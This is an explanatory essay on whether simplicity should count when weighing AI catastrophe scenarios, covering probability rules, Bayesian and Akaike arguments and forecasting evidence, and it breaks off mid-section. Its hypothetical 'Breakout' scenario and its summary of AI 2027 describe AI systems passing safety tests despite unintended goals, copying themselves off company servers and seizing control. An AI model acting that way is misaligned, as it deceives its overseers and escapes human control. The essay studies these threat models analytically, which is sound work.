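# Should simplicity count when choosing among AI catastrophe scenarios?

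## What makes one AI catastrophe scenario simpler than another?

An AI catastrophe scenario describes how advanced artificial intelligence might cause harm on the largest scale. The worst are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Nobody has observed one, so researchers and governments have to reason from scenarios, and they disagree about which to take seriously. Some expect a single AI system to seize control. Others expect people to lose influence slowly, worry more about terrorists with AI tools, or think several things will go wrong together.

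Occam's razor, the maxim against multiplying entities beyond necessity, is well regarded in science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, most philosophers think simpler theories are better, other things being equal. In a disagreement about AI catastrophe, one person may prefer the scenario with the fewest assumptions. Another may distrust any scenario in which many things must happen in turn, and a third may reply that if one step fails, some other route will do instead. All three are appealing to parsimony, a preference for fewer entities, causes or assumptions, or resisting such an appeal, but the first is counting assumptions, the second required steps, and the third alternative routes.

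### The main families of scenario

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems seize control from humans against their will. In the single-system version, one system becomes far more capable than its rivals and than any human institution. In the version with many systems, several take control, perhaps from different companies or countries, and they may cooperate or compete. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, calls these outcomes "unipolar" and "multipolar".

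In the gradual disempowerment scenario, people lose control without any AI rebelling or seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human work and thought. If AI does the work better, that dependence disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, who may end up unable to change what happens.

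Deliberate misuse means that people use AI to do harm on purpose, for example in a cyberattack or to make a new biological weapon. Here the system may work exactly as intended, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

Compounding failures are lesser harms that weaken a society until it collapses. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls such risks "accumulative", in contrast to "decisive" ones. In Jedlička's summary of the account (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption and the infringement of rights slowly converge and together set off a collapse that none would have caused alone.

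The boundaries between these families are loose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts active resistance by AI systems and passive surrender by humans under one heading, "loss of control", whether one system is involved or many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves its section of that name for the active kind and covers over-reliance on AI partly elsewhere. One family can also lead to another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes misuse that corrupts a training process and produces a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with what people intended. Whether takeover and gradual disempowerment count as two kinds of catastrophe or one is partly a choice about labels, which matters for any argument that counts kinds.

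### One path or a class of paths

The word "scenario" can mean a specific path, with dates, actors and methods, or a class of paths that share an endpoint. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a specific path. In the darker of its two endings, China steals the files of a fictional American company's best model early in 2027, AI systems take over AI research that year, and by 2030 they have killed almost everyone with a biological weapon. "Misaligned AI takes control from humans" is a class of paths that includes *AI 2027*.

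Eli Lifland, one of its authors, recalled in the podcast episode AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he gave the particular goals the AI systems adopt in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The biological weapon is also just one possible method. He thinks the outcome is overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned systems that run everything. He can therefore be fairly confident of the class of scenarios while thinking the whole path very unlikely.

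A class of scenarios is at least as probable as any path inside it, because if A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A. Karl Popper used this rule in an argument about simplicity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. If the events of *AI 2027* happen, an AI takeover happens, but a takeover could also happen in many other ways. When "gradual disempowerment" seems more believable than *AI 2027*, some of the difference may come from comparing a class with a path.

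A comparison of scenarios should also distinguish their endpoints. Sienicki and Sienicki separate extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and point out that an argument that AI could cause one does not show that it could cause the others. It is much easier to show that AI could cause a terrible disaster than to show that nobody would survive it or that the survivors could never rebuild.

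### Five meanings of "simpler"

Take two miniature stories, and call them Breakout and Drift.

In the breakout scenario, an AI system acquires a goal its developers did not intend, passes their safety tests anyway, copies itself to servers outside the company, and seizes the infrastructure people would need to stop it.

In the drift scenario, companies hand their decisions to AI systems to beat competitors, and armies do the same because they fear their rivals. In the end, people cannot take the decisions back.

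| What one counts | Breakout | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | 4 | 3 |
| Steps in time | 4 | 2 |
| Kinds of cause | 1 | 2 |
| Words | 35 | 27 |
| Adjustable quantities | 1 | 3 |

Drift is simpler on three of the five counts and Breakout on the other two, so two people could each count correctly and still call their own favourite the simpler story.

The number of claims is the number of separate things that must be true. Writing one sentence per claim gives counts of four and three, but these include only stated claims, and a shorter scenario may just leave more of its assumptions unstated. Breakout also requires that no rival system can stop the first. Drift requires that people don't organise against the change, and Jedlička objects that published gradual scenarios depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

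A scenario can have fewer steps in time than claims, because several claims can be true at the same time. Companies and armies can hand over their decisions in the same years, so Drift has two stages, the handover and the point of no return. Breakout has four stages because its four events have to happen in order.

The ranking reverses if we count kinds of cause, because a misaligned system drives everything in Breakout, while Drift needs both commercial competition and military rivalry. Philosophers distinguish the number of kinds of thing in a theory from the number of individual things, and Occam's razor is usually read as a preference for fewer kinds. On that reading, a takeover by a million copies of one model is no more complex than a takeover by a single copy. But the count depends on how we group causes. If commerce and war both count as "competition", Drift also has only one kind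 of cause, and the two scenarios are equally simple by this measure.

The length of a scenario's description depends on the language used, even though counting words looks like the most objective way to measure simplicity. A reader who knows the vocabulary needs only the three words "misaligned AI takeover", while one who doesn't needs a long paragraph. Information theory offers a partial remedy, because for some measures of length the choice of language matters less as the thing described gets longer, but this doesn't help much with thirty-word scenarios.

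Adjustable quantities are numbers that a theory leaves open. The standard example is fitting curves to data. A straight line, y = a + bx, has two adjustable quantities (a and b), and a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², has three. The extra one lets the parabola follow the data more closely, including any errors. A scenario has such numbers too, though its author seldom writes them down. Breakout depends mainly on how far the system's abilities exceed the defences against it. Drift depends on how fast businesses hand over control, how fast armies do, and the point beyond which people cannot reverse the handover. These counts are rough, and a critic could reasonably add to either.

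The same issues arise outside AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the simplicity of a theory's principles, which it calls elegance, from the simplicity of the world the theory describes, and says that gaining one typically means giving up some of the other. In its example, astronomers postulated an unseen planet, Neptune, to explain the disturbed orbits of other planets. This added an object to the world they described but avoided complicating the laws of motion.

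### The arithmetic of "and" and "or"

A conjunction is a claim that several things are all true. Its probability depends on conditional probabilities, where P(B given A) means the probability of B on the assumption that A has happened. For three claims the chain rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

To use invented numbers, suppose that in Breakout without the safety tests, the system has a 0.5 chance of acquiring an unintended goal. If it does, it has a 0.4 chance of copying itself to outside servers. If both happen, it has a 0.25 chance of seizing the infrastructure. The probability of the whole scenario is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05.

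The words "given that" matter because the steps depend on one another. Suppose a system copies itself out only if it has the unintended goal, and seizes infrastructure only after copying itself out. Then the overall chance of copying is 0.2, and the overall chance of seizure, which is also the chance of all three events, is 0.05. Multiplying the overall chances, 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05, would give 0.005, a tenth of the right answer.

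Adding a claim to a scenario can lower its probability or leave it unchanged but never raise it, because no conditional probability exceeds 1. Putting the safety tests back into Breakout, for example, cannot raise its probability above 0.05. A scenario stays at least as probable when a claim is removed, because every case of the original is also a case of the new one. Sienicki and Sienicki complain that popular accounts begin with a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its creators, when the mechanisms of harm require neither consciousness nor hostility. Dropping those two assumptions therefore cannot make the scenario less probable.

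Neither Breakout nor Drift contains the other, so although one has four claims and the other three, the count doesn't show which is likelier. Four claims with a conditional probability of 0.9 each are jointly more likely (about 0.66) than three with 0.5 each (0.125).

A disjunction is a claim that at least one of several things is true, and its probability can never be lower than that of any one of them. For two routes to catastrophe, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), where the subtraction avoids counting twice the cases in which both occur. If the short Breakout has a probability of 0.05 and Drift 0.04, the chance of at least one is between 0.05 and 0.09, depending on how likely they are to occur together. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that several independent risks raise the total risk, and that some may be anti-correlated, so that learning that a misaligned takeover is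 unrealistic may make catastrophic misuse more probable.

Two ways of modelling risk are named after these operations. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a conjunctive model as one in which disaster requires several conditions to hold together, and a disjunctive model as one in which any one of several conditions is enough. Its conjunctive example is Joseph Carlsmith's argument from six premises about power-seeking AI, and its disjunctive example is Nate Soares's argument that many separate things could each bring ruin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a conjunctive account of loss of control, in which an AI needs sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

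Both models are simplifications, according to the EA Forum entry. For example, a disaster might follow if A and B are both true, or if C is. The same risk can also be conjunctive or disjunctive depending on the question. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* treats the danger from any one project as conjunctive and the danger from all projects over time as disjunctive. So calling AI risk "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" may describe how someone has modeled the risk more than the risk itself.

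### Probable, convenient, or worth preparing for

People who argue over the simplest scenario may be after answers to three different questions.

One question is which scenario is most probable. The chain rule can answer this by logic alone only when one scenario contains another. To compare Breakout with Drift, someone has to estimate the conditional probabilities, and the evidence for these is thin. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes assessing loss-of-control risk as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

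Which scenario is easiest to reason about is a separate question. Philosophers distinguish between using simplicity to decide what to believe and using it to choose a working theory, and the two uses need different justifications. A researcher may study a single AI system with a single goal because that problem is tractable, without believing that the future will contain only one such system. A very detailed scenario can also help people think. Lifland accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but still thinks it valuable to work through specific hypotheses that are individually unlikely.

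Deciding which scenario to prepare for depends on severity and on what a precaution would achieve, as well as on probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and that some think it likely enough to merit attention because the consequences could be so severe. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but other routes and shared vulnerabilities still need to be examined. A planner with money for one safeguard might do better to spend it on a weakness that five improbable paths share than on the most probable path.

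## Why might simpler theories be more likely to be true, and do the reasons hold for future events?

Astronomers proposed Neptune to explain why another planet had strayed from its predicted path. Philosophers usually defend simplicity with cases like this, in which several theories account for the same observations. Breakout and Drift, however, describe catastrophes that haven't happened. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, points out in *Let's razor Ockham's razor* (1990) that we infer the future from the present even though the future doesn't explain the present. So a good reason to prefer simple explanations may not apply to forecasts.

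Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows where simplicity could make a difference. For two hypotheses, H1 and H2, and some evidence E:

P(H1 given E) / P(H2 given E) = [P(E given H1) / P(E given H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

P(H1) and P(H2) are the prior probabilities, or how probable the hypotheses were before the evidence came in. P(E given H1) is the likelihood of H1, or how probable H1 makes the evidence. In ordinary speech "likelihood" means probability, but in this sense an improbable hypothesis can have a high likelihood. Sober's example in *The probabilistic turn* (2015) is a noise in the attic. If gremlins were bowling up there, you would probably hear something, so the gremlin hypothesis has a high likelihood, but it is still very improbable.

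Bayes' theorem has no separate term for simplicity. Sober's *Parsimony* (2006) explains that if simplicity makes a hypothesis more probable, it must do so through the prior or the likelihood.

### Simplicity as a starting assumption

Richard Swinburne thinks simplicity needs no deeper justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that it is "an ultimate a priori epistemic principle that simplicity is evidence for ...", where "a priori" means that we can know this without examining the world. He also thinks that the simplest explanation of some phenomena makes the predictions most likely to come true, so his principle applies to future events, but only through a hypothesis that already explains something. If commercial competition is the simplest explanation of why companies have adopted AI so far, the principle supports forecasts based on competition. It doesn't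 directly rank two scenarios for 2035. The Encyclopedia adds that it can be hard to tell an a priori defence of simplicity from no defence at all, and Swinburne's view gives a sceptic little reason to change their mind.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys tried to make the assumption precise in 1921 by proposing that simpler equations get higher prior probabilities. Jeffreys later suggested a prior of 2^−k for an equation of complexity k, so each extra unit of complexity halves the prior.

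Karl Popper objected that Jeffreys's rule contradicts the axioms of probability by giving simpler equations higher priors. Every straight line, y = a + bx, is also a case of the parabola's equation, y = a + bx + cx², with c equal to zero, so the parabola's equation can't be less probable than the line's.

The same is true of scenarios. Suppose one forecaster expects companies alone to cause the loss of control in Drift, while another expects companies to cause it with some amount of military pressure, possibly none. The first forecast includes fewer causes, but it is a special case of the second, so it cannot be more probable.

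One way to repair Jeffreys's argument is to require that c is not zero in the more complex equation, so that the two equations exclude each other. Probability theory then allows the line to have the higher prior, but Sober asks why it should. If you knew nothing about how someone would drop a sharp pin onto a mile-long line, you wouldn't bet on it landing exactly at the beginning. Preferring c = 0 to all other values combined looks like that bet. Likewise, someone who thinks military pressure will be exactly zero needs some knowledge of armies to justify that belief.

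Popper's view was nearly the opposite of Jeffreys's. He valued simple theories because they rule out more and are therefore easier to refute. Three data points can refute the hypothesis of a straight line, while refuting a parabola takes at least four. But a theory that rules out more has more ways of being wrong, so it is often less probable. Popper accepted this because he didn't think science could show that its theories were probable. His view gives forecasters a reason to make bold claims that others can check, but it doesn't give planners a reason to believe them. Planners also can't safely test a theory of human extinction by waiting to see whether it fails.

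### Counting the possibilities

Michael Huemer examines four arguments for simplicity in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (2009). Two of them, which he calls the boundary asymmetry and numerousness accounts, concern prior probabilities and need no observations, so they might apply to the future as well as the past.

The boundary asymmetry account begins with the fact that a theory can be only so simple but can always be more complex. A catastrophe needs at least one cause, for example, but there is no limit to how many it could have. The probabilities of one cause, two causes, three causes and so on must add up to 1, so they have to approach zero as the number grows. The argument is sound, but it doesn't imply that one cause is more probable than three. Someone could give one cause a probability of 0.1, two causes 0.2, three causes 0.4, and four causes 0.15, then halve the figure for each additional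 cause. These probabilities add up to 1, and three is the most probable number of causes.

Huemer grants that such distributions are coherent, though a peak at three may look arbitrary if we know nothing about the subject. We do know that societies have several layers of defence against catastrophe, and a disaster may typically require more than one to fail. So the argument is a reason to doubt a scenario with five hundred independent causes, but it doesn't settle the disputes people actually have.

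The numerousness account depends on the fact that complex theories outnumber simple ones. For example, five possible causes of catastrophe give five single-cause scenarios and ten two-cause scenarios. If we think one cause and two causes are equally probable, and divide the probability evenly within each group, each single-cause scenario gets 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 and each two-cause scenario gets 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. Each simple scenario can still be more probable than each complex one even if the truth is more likely to be complex. With a probability of 0.4 for one cause and 0.6 for two, each single-cause scenario gets 0.08 and each two-cause scenario gets 0.06.

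This argument also applies to future events, but it only compares individual scenarios. It gives no reason to expect one cause rather than two, because we chose the probabilities of those two classes of scenario at the start. It therefore can't help a planner decide whether to prepare for single or combined causes.

The result also depends on how many causes we list. Huemer doubts that the numerousness account helps in philosophy, for example in choosing between physicalism (everything is physical) and dualism (mind and matter are distinct). He counts at least three theories with one basic kind of thing and only one with two kinds, so the account would favour dualism, the less simple theory. Defenders of simplicity reply that he has counted only the theories philosophers currently discuss. Before any evidence is considered, there could be many other basic kinds, and the possible pairs would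 then outnumber the kinds themselves. Similarly, someone who lists commerce, war and misaligned AI as causes of an AI catastrophe has three single causes and three pairs, so neither sort of scenario gains from being less numerous. If the same causes are divided more finely, there are more pairs than single causes, and the account favours single-cause scenarios.

Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, weighs theories by both their simplicity and their fit to the data. The essay *Occam's Razor*, from the rationality forum LessWrong, describes it as a weighted mixture of computer programs that predicts what comes next. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, and is then adjusted for how well the program fits all the data so far. A program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight, but can overtake it by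 fitting the data much better.

This scheme is designed for prediction, so it applies to the future more naturally than the other priors do. But it assigns weights to programs that must reproduce the observations, and Breakout and Drift are not such programs. A program that reproduced the present world in detail would be enormous, and if it allowed for chance, it might produce either future. Also, no computer can carry out the full calculation.

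People who borrow the idea informally tend to count English words instead. In the essay's example, "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it" is a short explanation of the pattern 0101010, but we still have to describe the pattern, because a witch could have produced any other sequence too. "A superintelligent AI finds a way" has the same defect. It is short because it leaves out what the system does and why other outcomes are less probable.

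### The record of science

A more practical argument, which Huemer calls the empiricist account, is that scientists prefer simple theories and have been very successful in finding true ones, so simplicity is probably a sign of truth. He worries that this is circular, because we may need to assume that simple explanations are better to conclude that scientific methods caused the success. The argument also doesn't explain why simpler theories would be more likely to be true.

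Simpler theories have sometimes left out a real cause. Darwin and Wallace explained the distribution of plants and animals by natural selection and migration, including rare journeys across oceans on currents or floating ice. In the 1950s Léon Croizat argued that the Earth's surface had moved and separated populations that had once lived together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory was less parsimonious because it added moving land to the mechanisms biologists already accepted. Geologists have since established that continents do move, though dispersal over oceans happens as well. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) questions the traditional preference for simple models, citing successes with complex ones.

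Even if simpler scientific theories had always proved true, that record would be hard to apply to an AI catastrophe. Scientists build such a record by proposing theories, testing them and replacing the failures, usually for phenomena they can observe repeatedly. No comparable record exists of people choosing the simplest story about an unprecedented disaster and later finding that it came true. Researchers can directly test whether simple forecasting methods do better on ordinary events, but that is a separate question.

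### What ten coin tosses can show

Huemer considers the likelihood account the most promising of the four. A simple theory typically fits a narrower range of observations than a complex one, so it deserves more credit when the observations fall within that range. Huemer gives the example of Urbain Le Verrier, who proposed one unseen planet to explain the orbit of Uranus. Le Verrier had at least two quantities to adjust, the planet's mass and its orbit. With 83 planets, he would have had 166 and could have fit almost any observations.

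The calculation is easy for a coin. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. Another is that it has a fixed but unknown bias, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally probable before any flips. The first is simpler because it has no adjustable quantity.

Suppose the coin lands heads in five of ten tosses. A fair coin can produce 1,024 equally probable sequences, of which 252 contain exactly five heads, so the likelihood is 252 / 1,024, or about 0.246. If the bias is unknown, all eleven possible results, from no heads to ten, are equally probable, so the likelihood is 1 / 11, or about 0.091. The evidence favours the fair coin by 0.246 / 0.091, or about 2.7 to 1. If we thought the two hypotheses equally probable beforehand, the fair coin now has a probability of about 0.73.

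| Heads in ten tosses | Probability if fair | Probability if bias unknown | What the evidence favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.091 | Fair, 2.7 to 1 |
| 7 | 0.117 | 0.091 | Fair, 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.044 | 0.091 | Unknown bias, 2.1 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 | Unknown bias, 93 to 1 |

Five or seven heads favor the simpler hypothesis, while eight or ten count against it. The ratio is exactly 1 before any toss, and it is still 1 after a single toss because both hypotheses make heads and tails equally probable. This kind of razor therefore needs data to act on. Huemer likewise says that the likelihood account in general gives a simple model no advantage before the evidence arrives.

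Assuming before the first toss that the coin is fair, just because that is simpler, would not change the chance we give to heads on the next toss, but it would greatly lower the chance we give to ten heads in a row. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024 if the coin is fair and 1 in 11 if the bias is unknown, about 93 times as high. Anyone who assumes the simple hypothesis without evidence may therefore badly underestimate extreme outcomes, which are the ones that matter in a discussion of catastrophe.

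For AI catastrophe scenarios, the data must come from events before the catastrophe. In an invented example, researchers might have a 0.6 chance of finding hidden goals in today's systems if the world were heading for Breakout, and a 0.3 chance if it were heading for Drift. Finding them would then double the odds of Breakout relative to Drift. The simplicity of either scenario would matter only if it had led to a more specific prediction about what researchers would find.

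A writer can get around this by adjusting a scenario until it fits the news, just as someone who has seen eight heads in ten tosses can propose that the chance of heads was always 0.8. Huemer answers that such a hypothesis has a higher likelihood but a lower prior, because it is only one of many versions its author could have written.

### Fitting the past too closely

Simplicity can also help with prediction even when the goal isn't to find the most probable theory. In one of Sober's examples, an experimenter heats a sealed pot and uses imperfect instruments to record the pressure of the gas inside at several temperatures. A sufficiently wavy curve will pass through every point, but it will overfit the data, meaning that it follows the errors as well as the real relationship and often predicts new readings poorly.

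In 1973 Hirotugu Akaike proved a way to correct for it. The estimate of how accurately a model will predict new data is:

log-likelihood of the model's best-fitting version − k

where k is the number of adjustable quantities. For example, suppose the best straight line has a log-likelihood of −20 and the best parabola −19.5. The line scores −20 − 2 = −22, the parabola −19.5 − 3 = −22.5, and the line is the better bet. If the parabola's log-likelihood were −18.5, its score would be −21.5 and it would win. A rival formula, the Bayesian information criterion, estimates how probable a model makes the data on average and usually has a heavier penalty. With 100 data points it subtracts about 2.3 for each adjustable quantity, where Akaike's subtracts 1.

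Akaike's theorem gives a reason to prefer simple models, but it assumes that the old and new data come from the same underlying process and that the new measurements cover the same range as the old ones. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI catastrophe. Sober reports that, because of the second assumption, the philosopher Malcolm Forster describes the theorem as a result about interpolation, or predicting between known points. The theorem doesn't cover extrapolation beyond them. Readings taken between 20 and 80 degrees can help predict the pressure in a pot at 50 degrees, but not what will happen at 500, when the pot may burst. A forecast about AI systems far more capable than any that now exist is more like the forecast for 500 degrees.

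Akaike's correction also deals with only one sort of error. McIntyre (2026) argues in *Parsimony and Overfitting* that parsimony protects against random noise but not systematic bias. McIntyre thinks that when philosophers' intuitions are wrong, the cause is usually bias, so philosophers can't use the scientist's reason for preferring simple theories. Judgements about how an AI catastrophe would unfold probably resemble philosophical intuitions more than thermometer readings. If the same films and essays have shaped everyone's judgements, those judgements may share a bias that choosing a simpler scenario wouldn't correct.

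Learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples, has a result similar to Akaike's. It concerns Occam algorithms, which look for a short rule that fits the examples. Daniel Herrmann has argued that the success of these algorithms does not justify preferring simpler hypotheses. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reject much of Herrmann's analysis, but they too see the algorithms as a practical tool rather than as proof that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. The standard guarantees in this field also assume that future examples will come from the same source as past ones.

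Kevin Kelly defends simplicity on grounds of efficiency, without relying on probability. He argues that investigators who prefer the simplest theory compatible with the data take a more direct route to the truth. Steel, in a review of Sober's 2015 book *Ockham's Razors*, says that Sober dismisses this alternative too quickly. But the advantage applies to a long investigation in which people can change their minds as evidence arrives, so it's much less reassuring if the evidence that would correct them is an existential catastrophe.

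### Background knowledge does the work

Sober concludes that simplicity has no single justification. When it makes a theory more plausible, the reason is particular facts about the subject. He illustrates this with Francis Crick's argument that all living things share an ancestor because nearly all of them use the same genetic code. A single origin of life is a simpler hypothesis than 27 separate origins, and it makes the shared code much less surprising. But that depends on two biological assumptions: many other codes would have worked, and changing an organism's code is usually harmful. If only one code could work, 27 origins would also produce a shared code, so the shared code would be no evidence for a single ancestor.

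Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, argues against the claim that the more parsimonious of two theories is more probable, other things being equal. If the "other things" include the prior and the likelihood, then by Bayes's theorem the two theories are equally probable, even though one is more parsimonious. If they don't, the more parsimonious theory can still have the same prior and likelihood as its rival, and so be no more probable.

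His example is a family tree with three branches, on each of which a species may gain or lose its wings. One theory is that exactly one change occurred, and the other is that exactly two did. If the chance of a change on each branch is 0.5, independently of the others, both theories have a prior of 0.375. If the chance is 0.1, the priors are 0.243 for one change and 0.027 for two. So parsimony seems to make a theory nine times as probable in the second case and no more probable in the first, and the rate of change accounts for the whole difference.

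The same calculation applies to future events. Suppose three safeguards protect against an AI accident, and each has a 0.8 probability of failing, independently of the others. The probability that exactly one fails is 3 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.096. The probability that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. Two failures are four times as probable as one, although the scenario with one is simpler. Whether the simpler scenario is more probable depends on how reliable the safeguards are, and once we know that, we can calculate the probabilities without appealing to parsimony.

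Jansson and Tallant are more optimistic about particular cases. In *Quantitative parsimony* (2017) they give a probabilistic justification for preferring fewer entities, and Roche spells out a condition under which it holds. In terms of causes, suppose A could produce a result alone, while B could produce it only with C. If A is at least as probable as B, and C is not certain to accompany B, then A is more probable than B and C together. This reasoning also works for future events, but the assumption that A is at least as probable as B is substantial. A takeover by one extraordinarily capable system may need fewer causes than a takeover by several ordinary ones, and still be less probable if such a system is much harder to build.

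### Leaving a cause out and denying it

Sober distinguishes two ways of applying Occam's razor to a cause. People who use the razor of silence make no claim about a cause they don't need, like agnostics, while those who use the razor of denial conclude that the cause is absent, like atheists.

Silence follows from probability theory, because removing a claim never makes a scenario less probable. Let A be the claim that competition between companies will lead people to lose control, and B the claim that military rivalry will contribute. Suppose A has a probability of 0.3, and B has a probability of 0.8 if A is true. Then:

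- A, with nothing said about B: 0.3
- A and B: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- A and not B: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

Dropping B from the second claim raises its probability from 0.24 to 0.3, while denying B lowers it to 0.06. Either version could be described as "the scenario with only commercial competition", but the one that leaves B out is five times as probable as the one that denies it. The version that denies B would be more probable than the claim that both causes operate only if B had a probability below 0.5 given A, and we need evidence about armies to know whether it does.

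The same distinction applies to numbers of causes. "At least one cause" can't be less probable than "at least two", but Sober notes that probability theory doesn't determine whether "exactly one" is more probable than "exactly two". LessWrong's glossary entry *Occam's razor* derives the razor from the rule that A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. That derivation supports leaving an extra cause unmentioned, but not claiming that it is absent, because "A and not B" is also a conjunction.

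In a 2018 review of *Ockham's Razors* in the journal *Mind*, Joel Velasco objects that "A" and "A and B" are not competitors, since a person can believe both. Someone who suspends judgement about B misses a truth if B is true. And if a lower risk of error were always reason enough to suspend judgement, we should suspend judgement about everything. So the mathematics is right, but it doesn't show that people ought to stop forming beliefs about extra causes. A government that makes no claim about military rivalry can't be wrong about it in its forecast, but it still has to decide whether to negotiate with other armies.

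Denial can also be reasonable when the prior probability is low. Velasco gives the example of a ticket in a large, fair lottery. Before the draw, you have no evidence that singles out your ticket as a loser, yet you should believe it will lose because so few tickets win. The same would be true of an AI scenario that depended on an extremely rare event, such as an asteroid strike in the same week as a cyberattack. We could leave the asteroid out and also say that it won't come, because astronomers know roughly how rare large impacts are.

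### Simple laws can have complicated histories

Suppose people accept that the world runs on simple principles. It is easy to conclude that the future will be simple too, but a short rule can generate a very complicated course of events. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply by four, and repeat:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.3, the sequence goes 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09, 0.32, 0.87 and does not settle down. Starting from 0.301, the first few values are almost the same, but after ten steps the first sequence is at 0.04 and the second is at 0.62. The law can be written in one line of algebra, but describing the history takes a long list of numbers, and predicting it requires a very exact starting point.

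Sober recounts that Leibniz thought the actual world was the best possible because it was "the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena". The LessWrong glossary makes the related point that the immensity of the universe doesn't count against it under Occam's razor. A few physical laws can govern an enormous number of stars.

Most justifications of simplicity apply to laws or other general principles that explain events, whereas a catastrophe scenario is a sequence of events. For example, "companies adopt whatever lets them undercut their rivals" is a simple principle, but in a world of thousands of companies and two hundred governments it could lead to a very complicated version of Drift. That complexity wouldn't be evidence against the principle. And a plausible principle doesn't make any one detailed history probable, because each added detail has to turn out true as well.

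A simple history can also have a complicated explanation. A room may stay at 20 degrees all winter, but only because of a boiler, a thermostat, a fuel supply and someone who pays the bill. Similarly, a century in which people stay safely in control of AI would look uneventful in a summary, but it might depend on more separate causes than either catastrophe.

### Projecting the past

Another defence of Occam's razor is specifically about the future. We can always invent a theory that fits the past perfectly by listing what happened. For example, a theory could state that no country used a nuclear weapon in war in 1946, none did in 1947, and so on through 2025, but three countries will do so in 2031. The list matches every year of the record, and someone could attach any other prediction to it equally well. A preference for simplicity penalises the list for all the information copied into it.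 On this view, the razor's purpose is to make us compress the past into a pattern from which we can learn something new.

This is a good argument against lists and against arbitrary exceptions. If a regularity has held under many conditions, it is better to forecast that it will continue than that it will stop after Tuesday, unless there is some reason for the change. The second forecast is worse because we could remove the exception without losing any of the fit to the past. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, since "everything will be different after Tuesday" is a short sentence. The argument also depends on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that all inductive inference presupposes this, and he thought that we rely on it out of habit rather than reason.

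So the razor gives forecasters a reason to assume that simple regularities will continue. It doesn't show whether Breakout or Drift is more likely, because neither requires a known regularity to break for no reason. Both could happen while companies keep competing and computers keep following the laws of physics.

Two equally simple regularities can support opposite expectations about the future. AI systems have become more capable year after year, and AI has never caused an existential catastrophe. Both statements are short and fit the whole record. Projecting the first implies that systems will eventually be able to do things no earlier system could, while projecting the second implies that even those systems won't cause an existential catastrophe. Whether both trends can continue depends on why there has been no catastrophe so far. If the systems have been too weak to cause one, the first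 trend gives us reason to expect the second to end. If safeguards have prevented one, we need to know whether they will still work against stronger systems.

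## Do simple forecasting methods predict better than complex ones?

Nobody can use catastrophes to test whether simple forecasting methods make smaller errors than complex ones, but researchers can use sales or elections, where forecasters soon find out whether they were right.

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. In 81 of them, the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

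Green and Armstrong call these estimates crude, partly because the studies defined simplicity differently. Ties also count in favour of the simple method. Armstrong was less cautious in Wharton Magazine, writing that violations of Occam's razor "have all been harmful", although the complex method won 16 of the 97 comparisons in the review.

The review's definition of simplicity matters more than the exact percentage. Green and Armstrong call a forecasting method simple if the people who use the forecasts can understand it, including how its parts fit together and how the forecast affects their decisions. They explicitly don't judge simplicity by the number of variables. In one of their examples, a researcher combined all 27 variables from nine models of US presidential elections into one model and gave each variable the same weight. Its error was 48% lower than that of the typical original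 model. This counts as a success for simplicity, although the combined model contained more causes than the originals. By the same standard, Breakout and Drift are about equally simple, since a reader can follow either.

### The Makridakis competitions

Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, has organised a series of open competitions, known as the M competitions, whose results have been published since 1982. Entrants receive the past values of many quantities and predict the next ones, and the organisers score the predictions against what happened.

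One of the simple methods in these contests is exponential smoothing, which corrects the last forecast by a fraction of its error:

new forecast = old forecast + a × (latest value − old forecast)

When a is 0.3, an old forecast of 10 and an actual value of 14 give a new forecast of 11.2. The basic version has one adjustable quantity, a. An even simpler method forecasts no change, after allowing for the season.

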